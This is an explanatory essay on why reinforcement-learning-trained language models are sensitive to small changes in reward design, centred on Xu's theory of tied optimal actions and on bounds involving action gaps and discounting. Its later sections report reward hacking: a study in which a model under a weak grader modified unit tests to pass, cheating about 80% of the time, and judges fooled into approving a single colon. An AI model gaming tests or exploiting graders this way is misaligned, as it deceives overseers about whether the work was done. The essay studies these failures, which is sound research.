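# Why policies trained by reinforcement learning are sensitive to reward design, and what theory of their stability exists

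## What the question asks, and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. A reward function gives each output a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, both to make models answer in ways people like and to make them better at mathematics and programming. The result depends heavily on how the developer writes the reward, sometimes on details that look too small to matter.

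Suppose a model that answers mathematics questions gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can answer in prose or in JSON, a structured data format. It is equally accurate in both and uses each about half the time. The developer then adds a bonus of 0.01 for JSON. A correct answer now gets 1.01 in JSON and 1.00 in prose, so the model maximises its reward by always using JSON. The same would be true with a bonus of 0.0001. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses nearly this example and argues that a model's style can "snap" to the favoured format rather than shift gradually.

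The numbers here are invented, but developers do write rewards of this general shape. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes one that pays 0.1 for putting reasoning and answer inside the required tags and a further 1 if the answer is right. (In that scheme a badly formatted answer earns nothing at all, so the format rule is a gate as well as a bonus.)

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a messier case from production. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. It took months to trace this unintended habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score an output higher if it mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. During training, though, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion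 in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. The case is not a clean measurement of a small cause with a large effect, because OpenAI calls the rewards "particularly high" without giving their size, and reusing model outputs as fine-tuning data also reinforced the habit.

In July 2025, Xu, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, asked which mathematical mechanisms make a trained policy so sensitive to how a developer writes the reward. When a model cheats, rambles or ignores instructions, developers add a penalty, curate the preference data, or write down principles for the model to follow. Xu criticises these fixes as "inherently reactive". They can work, but they don't guarantee how the model will respond to the next adjustment. His explanation for the sensitivity is that when two or more actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change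 in the reward can make the best policy change abruptly. He concedes that the analysis is mainly theoretical and offers engineers no new algorithm.

### Rewards, policies and values

A policy is the rule a model uses to choose what to do, and it gives a probability for each possible action in each state. The standard textbook setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows which action, and a reward for each step. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates it with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F.

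Switching the heater on in a cold room earns nothing at that moment. It pays later, which is why the theory works with values as well as rewards. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all rewards from there on,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action, usually written Q(s, a), is the same sum when the first step is a and the policy takes over afterwards. An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest possible value from every state, and it does so by choosing only actions whose value is highest when everything after them goes as well as possible. There may be many such policies. If two actions tie, a policy that always takes one of them is optimal, and so is any mixture of the two.

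Text generation fits this scheme in two ways. In the token-by-token view, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token. The reward is usually zero until the end, so without discounting, the sum of rewards equals the score of the finished response, as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out. The whole response can therefore also be treated as one action, chosen from all possible responses and given one score. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that a one-turn task then reduces to a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a context and a single action that leads to no further states.

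Most consequences of a tie are easier to see in the whole-response view, because there the value of a response is its reward. Xu works token by token with a discount factor γ strictly below 1, and his bounds contain the factor 1/(1 − γ). Lambert reports that RLHF implementations usually set γ to exactly 1, which makes that factor infinite, so Xu's constants can't be applied directly to an ordinary training run.

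### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a trained model. Lambert describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a base model on question-and-answer examples, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model that can score any response. Finally, the language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, the objective normally also includes a KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the reference model it started from.

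Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, or runs the generated code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, which paired it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. A verifier is in some ways more objective than a model of human taste, but its results depend on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Changing the configuration therefore changes the reward, though a developer may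 not think of it that way.

### What has to be fixed before "sensitive" means anything

The question is about the reward-policy map, the function that takes a reward and returns either the policy that is optimal for it or the policy that training on it produces. When several policies are optimal, the map also needs a rule for picking one. The map is sensitive if a small change in the reward causes a large change in the policy, so we have to define how to measure both changes.

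Xu measures the difference between two rewards by its largest value over all states and actions. The JSON bonus is small by that standard, since it changes no response's score by more than 0.01. Another measure is the average difference over the outputs a model typically produces, which can give a very different result. Suppose a bug in the verifier gives a reward of 2 to one odd string that the model writes once in a million responses. The largest difference is then 2, but the average is two millionths, which is 2,500 times smaller than the average effect of the JSON bonus. Yet the policy that maximises the buggy reward prints the odd string in reply to everything. Fluri, Lang and colleagues study this gap for learned rewards in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A reward model can have low error on its data and still yield a policy with large regret, meaning that the policy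 falls far short of the best achievable true reward. This happens mainly because optimisation moves the policy away from the outputs on which the error was measured.

The largest difference between two reward functions can also be high when the incentives are the same. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every possible response produces a difference of 5 but doesn't change any choice between responses. A distance between rewards is therefore at best a rough guide to how much the incentives have changed.

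Theoretical work usually compares policies by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the model in the opening example goes from half JSON to all JSON, and changes nothing else, the distance is 0.5. Developers more often track the rate of some behaviour, such as how many responses mention a goblin. A bound on total variation distance is useful because no such rate can change by more than that distance. But a large distance can come from a change that hardly anyone would care about. If a model used to open every reply with "Sure" and now opens every reply with "Certainly", the distance is 1, the maximum.

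The distance between two policies also depends on whether it is measured per token or per response. Two policies that differ by only 0.01 at each token can differ by as much as 0.99 over a 500-token response, because the small chances of divergence accumulate. Xu's results are per state, which here means per token, so a small distance in them does not guarantee a small distance over the whole response.

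### Three troubles that share a name

People call a training process unstable for several largely unrelated reasons. Reward sensitivity, as just defined, concerns how much two policies differ when they are trained on slightly different rewards. The JSON bonus is an example of this.

A reward can also be wrong from the start. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier emits, and they mention language-model judges that can be led to approve a response consisting of a single colon. Here we compare one policy under two rewards, the training reward and the true reward. A policy that has learned to print colons may be stable, since small changes to the judge might not change it and every repeat of the training run might produce the same policy. Correcting it requires a better judge, and making the reward-policy map smoother would not help.

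Training runs can also break down partway through, with accuracy collapsing or outputs degenerating. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a format rule that required fewer than 70 characters after the final answer, to stop a model from trailing off into gibberish. Training under this rule could collapse early. The collapse arose on the way to the reward's optimum, not from the optimum itself, since a model that solved the problem and then stopped would have earned full reward. In *SSRL* (2025), leaving out a format reward caused response length to grow drastically.

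In Xu's title, "cliff" means a jump in the best policy when the reward changes. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) had already used the word differently in *Cliff Diving*, for sudden drops in expected reward as the model's parameters move along the direction of a training update, with the reward function held fixed.

### The optimal policy and the one that training reaches

The argument about JSON concerned the optimal policy, but no one trains a model to optimality. Training starts from a particular model, samples a limited number of responses, and stops after a limited number of steps. Xu says that his theory concerns the true optimum. It leaves out the noise of sampling and gradient updates, which he says could keep a policy from settling where the reward leaves several options nearly equal.

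The distinction can favour stability. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compare training on two rewards that differ only on outputs the starting model rarely produces. They prove that the two trained policies stay within total variation distance ε up to training time T if the starting probability of those outputs is at most 2ε / (Δ·exp(10B²T)). Here Δ is the largest difference between the rewards on those outputs, and B measures the size of the numerical features the model uses to represent outputs. An output contributes to the training update in proportion to its probability, so the reward on an output the model almost never produces has little effect on the update.

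The odd string had a starting probability of one in a million and a reward error of 2. With B = 1, T = 1 and ε = 0.1, it meets the condition, which allows a starting probability of up to about 4.5 in a million. The optimal policy always prints the string, but the reward error barely affects the trained policy. At T = 2 the limit falls to about two in ten billion, so the guarantee no longer applies, though the policy does not necessarily jump. The proof also assumes a simplified model, a single prompt and exact gradients. But the mechanism is plausible in real training. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the size of a format penalty made little difference to the results because only a tiny fraction of responses broke the format, which is consistent with this mechanism.

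Training can also change a policy when the reward does not favor any change. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training language models on rewards assigned by coin toss. Every response then has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal, including the starting one. The models changed anyway, and two versions of a model changed by different amounts even though they received identical sampled responses and identical random rewards. A theory of optimal policies cannot explain that difference. Proving that the optimum jumps or is stable therefore does not establish that a given training run will behave the same way.

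### Why equal reward is not good enough for text

In Go, if two moves give the same chance of winning, a program that switches from one to the other after a small change in training loses nothing, because the goal is to win. Xu observes that a language model's output, by contrast, is itself the product. Users read the text, rely on the explanation and paste the code into larger programs, while the reward is only a rough proxy for whether the output was any good. Two policies with the same average reward can therefore serve users very differently.

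Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make the point formally for the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. They measure language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's, and prove that when only the final answer is rewarded, this divergence can grow without limit while reward rises or stays level. In their experiments, drift actually occurred when the task was new to the model, so that training could not simply draw out reasoning it already had. Separate runs from the same starting model and the same data also developed different language. Drift matters for safety because developers read reasoning text to check what a model is doing.

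A reward based only on the final answer is 1 for both a careful derivation and a lucky guess with a justification made up afterwards. On a hard problem, an enormous number of responses may tie at that score, and the reward provides no basis for choosing among them.

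## Why tied optimal actions make the best policy jump

Xu's explanation starts from ties like these. He splits the reward-policy map into three steps. The reward determines the value of every action, the values determine which actions are best, and some rule then picks a policy from among the best actions. A small change in the reward causes only a small change in the values, but it can change the set of best actions. If two actions are tied for best, even a tiny difference between their new values removes one of them from the set.

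The optimal value Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and making the best possible choices afterward.

### Values change smoothly

Optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation.

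Take two rewards that differ by at most ε at every state and action, and let D be the largest difference between their optimal values. Now subtract one Bellman equation from the other. The reward terms differ by at most ε. The continuation terms differ by at most γD, since the maximum of a list of numbers cannot move further than the number in the list that moves most. So D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to

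D ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

This is Xu's Proposition 2.4, and he presents it as a standard result. It gives the map from rewards to optimal values a Lipschitz constant of 1/(1 − γ), meaning that the values move by at most that many units for each unit of change in the reward. With γ = 0.99 the constant is 100, so a bonus of 0.01 can move a value by at most 1. That sounds like a lot when the reward itself runs from 0 to 1, but a value moves that far only if the reward changes in the same direction at every later token, for ever. Adding 0.01 to the reward of every token does it, because 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1. (In that case all the values rise together and no choice changes.)

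### The best set can shrink but cannot admit a bad action

Xu next uses Berge's maximum theorem (1959), which *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states clearly. The theorem applies when the quantity to be maximised varies continuously with some parameter, and the set of permitted choices is compact (as any finite set is) and also varies continuously. The maximum then varies continuously, and the set of maximisers is upper hemicontinuous. This means that any open region containing all the maximisers will also contain all the new maximisers after a small enough change in the parameter. The theorem does not guarantee lower hemicontinuity, which would mean that any open region containing at least one maximiser still contains one after a small enough change.

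Suppose that, in a finite vocabulary, "Thus" and "Therefore" both have value 1 as the next token, and no other token has a value above 0.9. If no value changes by more than 0.04, these two stay at or above 0.96 and all others stay at or below 0.94, so no other token can become optimal. But if "Thus" rises to 1.0001 while "Therefore" stays at 1, "Therefore" is no longer optimal. Xu's Lemma 2.5 gives the general version, with the reward as the parameter.

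The lemma implies that a small enough change to the reward can move the best policy only to actions that were already tied for best. If gibberish scored clearly worse than a sensible answer under the old reward, such a change can't make gibberish optimal.

The discontinuity in the best policy comes from taking the maximum. Xu rejects the explanation that it comes from the abruptness of right-or-wrong rewards. Token sequences within a fixed length limit form a finite set, and every function on a finite set is continuous in the mathematical sense, even one that takes only the values 0 and 1.

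His Theorem 2.7 covers the stable case, in which every state has a single best action, both for the original reward and for all rewards close to it. The optimal policy then changes continuously with the reward. If the actions are tokens, this means the policy does not change at all until the reward has changed by some minimum amount, because the policy picks one token per state and there is no token halfway between "Thus" and "Therefore".

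### Breaking a tie with an arbitrarily small reward

Suppose that under a reward R₀ the actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in state s₀. To prove that the policy jumps, Xu needs rewards arbitrarily close to R₀ that make a₂ strictly better. But a reward at one step affects the values of all the steps leading up to it, so a change meant for one action may shift many values. Xu therefore works backwards, writing down the values he wants and then finding a reward that produces them.

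The values he wants are the old ones with a single change, namely that a₂ in state s₀ is worth ε more. Call this new table of values Q_ε. (When actions form a continuum he has to raise a smooth bump around a₂, but for tokens one entry is enough.) Turning the Bellman equation round gives the reward:

R_ε(s, a) = Q_ε(s, a) − γ · E[max Q_ε(s′, a′)].

Q_ε solves the Bellman equation for R_ε by construction. For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so Q_ε is the table of optimal values for R_ε. Xu shows that R_ε differs from R₀ by at most (1 + γ)ε. The difference is actually at most ε, because both terms on the right can only rise, by at most ε and γε, and one is subtracted from the other. The only optimal action in s₀ under R_ε is a₂, however small ε is.

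In text generation, a model never returns to an earlier prefix, and only one token leads to any given prefix. So R_ε adds ε to the reward for writing a₂ after s₀ and subtracts γε from the reward for the token just before, whose value would otherwise rise because it leads to a better state. All other rewards stay the same. A developer would simply add the bonus without the subtraction, which also makes a₂ strictly best in s₀. The subtraction keeps the other values fixed, which makes the proof tidier.

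If a rule that picks one best action per state picks a₁ under R₀, it must pick a₂ under R_ε for every positive ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the rewards converge to R₀, but the policy for R_ε still picks a₂ where the policy for R₀ picks a₁. If the rule picks a₂ under R₀, raising a₁ instead produces the same jump. This is Proposition 2.9, and it holds for any tie-breaking convention, such as taking the first action in alphabetical order.

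### How far the policy jumps

A rule that mixes the tied actions does no better. Imagine a model that can solve a certain problem by algebra, by drawing a diagram or by checking cases. All three styles always give the right answer and earn a reward of 1, and the model uses each a third of the time. The developer adds a bonus for algebra. The optimal policy now uses algebra every time, and the total variation distance between the two policies is

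½ × (|1 − 1/3| + |0 − 1/3| + |0 − 1/3|) = 2/3.

The jump doesn't depend on the size of the bonus, so it is the same for 0.01 and 0.000001. In general, if the policy spreads its probability equally over m tied actions, any bonus for one of them moves the policy by (m − 1)/m (Xu's Proposition 2.10). This distance is 0.9 for ten styles and 0.999 for a thousand. A penalty on algebra moves the policy less than a bonus does, by only 1/3, because the model still divides its answers between diagrams and cases.

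Xu proves the discontinuity for rules that pick a single action and for the equal split. The result extends to other mixtures because any rule that divides its probability among m tied actions gives at least one of them 1/m or less. Adding the bonus to that action moves the policy by at least (m − 1)/m. The equal split therefore has the smallest worst-case jump of any rule, but it is still discontinuous. Avoiding the discontinuity requires giving up exact optimality, as KL penalties and entropy bonuses do.

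In the example above, one choice determined the style of the whole response. When a model generates a response token by token, a large jump in the policy at one state hardly matters if the model almost never generates the prefix that leads there.

### An action gap keeps the policy where it is

The action gap, Δ, is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) proposed ways of computing values that widen this gap without changing which policies are optimal. It also found in experiments that the gap plays a central role in how well a policy performs when it picks the action with the highest estimated value and the estimates are imperfect. The gap also protects a policy against changes in the reward.

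The argument takes two steps. If every value moves by less than Δ/2, the best action falls by less than Δ/2 and its closest rival rises by less than Δ/2, so they can't change places. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves this, and also proves that a finite problem with a unique optimal policy always has a positive gap. And a reward change of ε moves values by at most ε/(1 − γ), as shown above. The best action therefore stays the same as long as

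ε < Δ(1 − γ) / 2.

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.0005.

That allowance is very small for a fairly large gap because the formula must cover the worst case, in which the rival's continuation gains 0.0005 and the best action's continuation loses 0.0005 at every later token. Over an endless discounted future, each change adds up to 0.05, so together they close the gap of 0.1. A bonus given only once per response has far less effect.

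Suppose again that the whole response is one action, and that the model is right 80% of the time in prose and 78% of the time in JSON, a gap of 0.02. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.01 for JSON, JSON is worth 0.79 and prose 0.80, so the optimal policy still uses only prose. With a bonus of 0.03, JSON is worth 0.81 and the optimal policy uses only JSON. The switch happens at a bonus of 0.02, which closes the gap and creates a tie.

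A gap between the best action and the next best therefore moves the jump to a different reward. If one reward gradually changes into another with a different best action, the two actions must tie somewhere along the way, because their values change continuously. A developer who knew the accuracy gap between two formats could calculate how large a bonus would switch the optimum from one to the other. The optimal policy stays the same as the bonus rises toward that threshold, then switches completely once the bonus passes it.

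### What a jump can cost

The values also limit how much damage a jump can do, at least as the old reward counts damage. Let π₀ be optimal under the old reward and π₁ under the new one, with the two rewards at most ε apart. Any single policy has values under the two rewards that differ by no more than ε/(1 − γ). So when we go back to the old reward, π₁ loses at most that much compared with its value under the new reward. Under the new reward π₁ does at least as well as π₀. And π₀, in turn, is worth at most ε/(1 − γ) less under the new reward than under the old. Adding the two losses, π₁ falls short of the old optimum by at most

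2ε / (1 − γ).

*The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) states this as a lemma. A similar result holds for errors in estimated values. Bertsekas showed in 1987 that small errors cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance when a policy picks the action with the highest estimate, and Singh and Yee slightly tightened that result in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994).

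For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0005, the bound is 0.1, which matches the gap that a reward change of this size was just enough to overturn in the earlier calculation.

In the example with three solution styles, the jump of 2/3 causes no loss under the old reward, because algebra was always right. If readers find the diagrams easier to follow, the jump makes them worse off, but accuracy doesn't change, so a developer who watches only accuracy won't notice. More generally, when ε/(1 − γ) is small, a jump can seriously harm only qualities that the reward leaves out.

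*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied how many samples an algorithm needs if it first estimates its environment and then computes the best policy for the estimate. The proof required the best action to be clearly separated from the others, so the method added a little random noise to the rewards to break any ties. According to a later survey, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that the noise was unnecessary, because the sample-size guarantee holds for any optimal deterministic policy that the algorithm returns for its estimate. Someone who wants only a high value can ignore ties, because any of the tied policies will do.

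### Whether ties are common enough to matter

The obvious objection to Xu is that exact ties hardly ever happen. Two responses with scores x and y tie only when x = y, which is a line in the plane of possible scores and so has no area. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses this argument in any number of dimensions to show that a reward function drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of producing a tie between distinct options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to whole courses of behaviour and proves that, for any given γ between 0 and 1, almost every reward function has a unique optimal pattern of visits to states. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) instead holds the reward fixed and varies the environment, and finds a unique optimal policy in all environments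 except a set of measure zero (one with no volume).

But a verifier returns only 0 or 1, not a value drawn from a continuous distribution, so many responses get the same reward. If a correct solution has twenty places where either of two wordings would work, those choices alone give 2²⁰ responses, about a million, that all get a reward of 1.

Ties are even more extensive when each token is treated as an action. With no discounting, the optimal value of a token is the chance of reaching a correct answer if the model continues as well as possible. A model that continued optimally could recover from almost any word and still reach the right answer, so in most states nearly the entire vocabulary ties for best. This optimum is an imperfect guide to real training, which depends on how well the model actually continues. A real model is probably a bit less likely to get the answer right after writing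 an irrelevant word in the middle of a proof.

Ties are fragile for the same geometric reason they are rare. A random pair of scores almost never lands on the line x = y, so adding a little random noise to both scores will almost certainly move a tied pair off that line. Xu's proof constructs one particular change that breaks the tie, but nearly any change would break it.

The objection is stronger for learned reward models, which give scores on a continuous scale. Propositions 2.9 and 2.10 strictly require exact ties, and two responses will rarely get exactly the same score. But we should expect many near ties. Suppose a reward model adds an independent random error, uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.01, to the score of each of the million equally good responses above. One response now scores highest, but its average lead over the runner-up is about 0.01 divided by a million, or one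 hundred-millionth. The optimal policy is unique, but a further tiny change in the reward can replace it with another.

The random noise in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier* has the same problem. It guarantees a gap of at least ξδ(1 − γ)/(3|S||A|²), where ξ is the size of the noise, δ is the accepted chance of failure, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With ξ = 0.01, δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99, one state and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the guaranteed gap is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The typical gap would be larger, but breaking ties at random still makes the policy unique without making it stable.

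Exact ties are rare, which limits the propositions as Xu states them, but I don't consider this a serious objection to the mechanism. Whether the policy jumps depends on how the gaps in value between actions compare with the changes developers make to their rewards. Xu does not measure these gaps, so it is unclear how often a real adjustment is large enough to change which action is optimal.

### Discounting breaks ties of length

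Another objection concerns the discount factor. Xu says that under a reward for accuracy alone, a short and a long chain of reasoning that reach the same correct answer are equally optimal, but he also assumes that γ is below 1. These statements conflict if the reward arrives at the end of the response, because a correct answer that finishes at token τ is then worth γ^(τ−1), which is higher for the shorter response. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer of 200 tokens is worth about 0.0014 more than one of 201. Likewise, prose and JSON tie exactly only if they take the same number of tokens.

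Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, put this effect to use. They show that when γ is close to 1, the discounted value of a policy is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct responses. Accuracy dominates, and length decides between policies that are equally accurate. They prove that a policy which remains optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1 has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses.

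"Sufficiently close" matters here. One of their examples compares two kinds of policy. One always succeeds but takes three or four steps, and the other takes two steps and succeeds with probability p. If p is 0.9 and the reliable policy takes three or four steps equally often, the optimal policy switches at γ ≈ 0.932. Lowering the discount factor from 0.94 to 0.93 therefore reduces the optimal policy's accuracy from 100% to 90%. Developers may think of the discount factor as a technical setting, but a small change in it can also change the optimal policy abruptly.

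If any policy is allowed, a discounted reward for correctness favours printing the answer without reasoning. Real models can't solve hard problems that way. Ayoub and colleagues' theorem also holds for a restricted set of policies, which is closer to a real model's situation.

They trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting. They applied the discount only to reasoning tokens and only to the reward for correctness. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's average response from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. It shortened Llama 3 8B's from 125 tokens to 109, with accuracy at about 81% in both cases. On a harder set of olympiad problems, Phi-4's responses shrank from 1,060 tokens to 708, and its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%.

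The stable accuracy is less surprising given that Ayoub and colleagues selected, for each model and dataset, the setting with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy matched or beat the undiscounted run. When they varied γ on a smaller model, stronger discounting reliably shortened the responses but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts. Response lengths also fell by a moderate fraction rather than collapsing to the shortest correct answer. These results are evidence that a small incentive can break a tie between correct answers of different lengths in real training, but not that it does so in one jump. Ayoub and colleagues deliberately slowed the change with a KL penalty, because a policy that shortens its answers too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

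Developers usually train reasoning models without discounting (γ = 1), as in RLHF. *SPPO* (2026) calls this standard for reasoning tasks in which the reward comes only at the end, and *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls it common practice for language models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used it in a large training run with a simple rule-based reward. At γ = 1, short and long correct answers tie again, so in this respect Xu's account of verbosity fits ordinary practice better than it fits his own assumptions.

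### The bounds without discounting

At γ = 1, his protected range Δ(1 − γ)/2 shrinks to zero and his bound on lost value no longer rules anything out. But the argument can be repaired because responses have a maximum length.

Let D_k be the largest difference between the optimal values under the two rewards when the model can write at most k more tokens. If each token carries its own reward, and the rewards differ by at most ε per token, then D₁ ≤ ε. With k tokens left, the Bellman equation adds one more reward difference to whatever difference remains afterwards, so D_k ≤ ε + D_(k−1). Working back from the end gives

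D_k ≤ kε.

For a response of at most T tokens, T therefore replaces 1/(1 − γ). *MF-OMO* (2022), a paper on games with very many players, proves a more general version in which the environment may also change. The environment term is zero here because appending a token works the same way under both rewards.

If the reward comes only at the end, the two rewards can differ only once per response. Then D_k ≤ ε for every k, and the length drops out altogether. The gap argument and the argument about lost value go through as before with the new constants:

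| Setting | Most that a value can move | Reward change that leaves the best action alone when Δ = 0.1 | Most that the new policy can lose under the old reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 100ε | below 0.0005 | 200ε |
| Undiscounted, reward at each of up to 500 tokens | 500ε | below 0.0001 | 1,000ε |
| Undiscounted, reward only at the end | ε | below 0.05 | 2ε |

The figures for rewards per token apply to the first token of the response. Later differences have fewer tokens over which to accumulate, so the protected range grows to 0.005 with ten tokens left. Longer responses shrink the range for early tokens. Ayoub and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens in their larger runs, where the range for the first token would be about 0.000012 at full length.

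The best policy still jumps at a tie. If several responses share the top score at γ = 1, adding any positive amount to one of their scores makes that response the only best one.

A verifier's mark, a format bonus for the finished response and the score from a typical reward model all arrive at the end of the response, so the last row of the table usually applies. Its bound on the loss is much tighter than the one from Xu's constants. A bonus adds between 0 and ε to the reward for each response, so the new optimal policy can lose at most ε under the old reward, rather than the 2ε in the table. If a developer adds 0.01 for JSON to a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy's accuracy can therefore fall by at most one percentage point, however much its answers change in other ways.

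## What an incomplete reward leaves the policy free to do

The bound on lost accuracy covers only what the reward measures. To deal with everything else, Xu splits the true reward, the one that would capture all that the designer wants, into the training reward and a missing part:

R_true = R_train + R_missing.

His Proposition 3.1 gives conditions under which a policy that is optimal for R_train is suboptimal for R_true. He uses it to explain why models ignore instructions, cheat on tests and invent justifications for their answers. Unlike the theorem about ties, the proposition involves no jump. Most of the cases he cites as evidence illustrate the proposition rather than the theorem.

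### Optimal in training, but worse than it could be

Suppose a user asks for the solution to a problem in under 100 words. The training reward is 1 for a correct answer and ignores length, while the designer's true reward adds 0.5 for keeping to the limit. A model that always solves the problem but keeps to the limit only one time in four receives a training reward of 1 and an average true reward of 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.125. A model that also always kept to the limit would receive the same training reward but a true reward of 1.5.

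In Xu's general version, the policy is strictly suboptimal for the true reward if it has some chance of reaching a state s₀ where an action a₂ meets two conditions. First, a₂ must tie for best under the training reward. Second, a₂ must have a positive advantage on the missing part, meaning that taking a₂ and then following the policy earns more of R_missing, on average, than following the policy from s₀.

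The proof is short because, for a fixed policy, the values under the two parts of the reward add up. The gain from switching to a₂ is therefore

Q_true(s₀, a₂) − V_true(s₀) = [Q_train(s₀, a₂) − V_train(s₀)] + [Q_missing(s₀, a₂) − V_missing(s₀)].

The first bracket is zero because a₂ ties for best in training. The second is the advantage, which is positive by assumption. In text generation without discounting, a model passes through any prefix at most once, so the average gain per response is the probability of reaching s₀ times the advantage. In the example, the choice comes at the start, so the gain equals the advantage, 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

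This argument does not compare two similar training rewards. The part missing from the reward can be of any size, and the policy would fall short even if it changed smoothly with the reward.

The proposition also doesn't predict that training will make a model disobedient. A policy that always keeps to the word limit is just as optimal for the training reward, and it can't be improved in this way. The training reward therefore can't explain why a model would take what Xu calls "the path of least resistance". That must depend on something else, such as the starting model's tendencies or how the training algorithm works.

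### When a tiny bonus is enough

Proposition 3.2 applies the theorem about ties to reward design. If a₁ and a₂ tie for best, then for any ε > 0 some reward within ε of the original makes a₂ strictly better than a₁. The proof uses the same construction as the theorem's, with the change in values scaled to ε/(1 + γ).

In the word-limit example, a bonus of 0.001 for short answers makes them the only optimal ones, so the share of answers within the limit rises from 25% to 100%. The developer doesn't need to know that obeying the limit is worth 0.5, because any positive bonus has the same effect on the optimal policy. But this works only if short and long answers would otherwise earn the same reward. If short answers earned less because they were less accurate, the bonus would have to exceed the difference.

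The two propositions call for different evidence. A single training run that earns a high reward and behaves badly is enough to illustrate Proposition 3.1. To show that the reward-policy map jumps, or even that it is steep, researchers have to train the same starting model on two rewards that they know to be close, and end up with policies that are far apart. None of the single-reward cases that Xu takes from other researchers does this. (His own training experiment combines several reward models.)

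### Tampering with tests

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned the same kinds of programming task. One copy had a weak grader, which didn't detect when the model modified the unit tests that check whether code works. By the end of training, that copy cheated about 80% of the time, while the copy with a stricter grader attempted to cheat almost 0% of the time.

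Xu calls the cheating a rational response to an incomplete reward, which seems right. But the two graders' rewards were not close. The weak grader gave full reward to a program that passed only because the model had changed the tests. If the strict grader gave such a program nothing, their rewards for it differed by the maximum possible amount.

The average difference between the rewards may have been small at first, if the starting model seldom tampered with tests. In that respect the case resembles the verifier bug that gives too much reward to one odd string. This sensitivity is real, but it isn't the kind Xu proves, because his theorem measures the largest difference between rewards.

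The case may not involve a tie either. Over all possible programs, an honest solution earns as much as a tampered one, but a real model can't write every program. If it solves a problem honestly 60% of the time and tampering always works, tampering has an expected reward of 1 and an honest attempt has 0.6. A tiny penalty for tampering would not change the best choice.

One could test for a jump in the policy's behavior with a series of graders between the weak and the strict one. Suppose a grader catches tampering with probability q and then gives no reward, so tampering earns an expected reward of 1 − q. If the model solves a problem honestly with probability p, the optimal policy switches from tampering to honesty at q = 1 − p. With p = 0.6, raising the detection rate from 39% to 41% changes the optimal policy from always tampering to never tampering.

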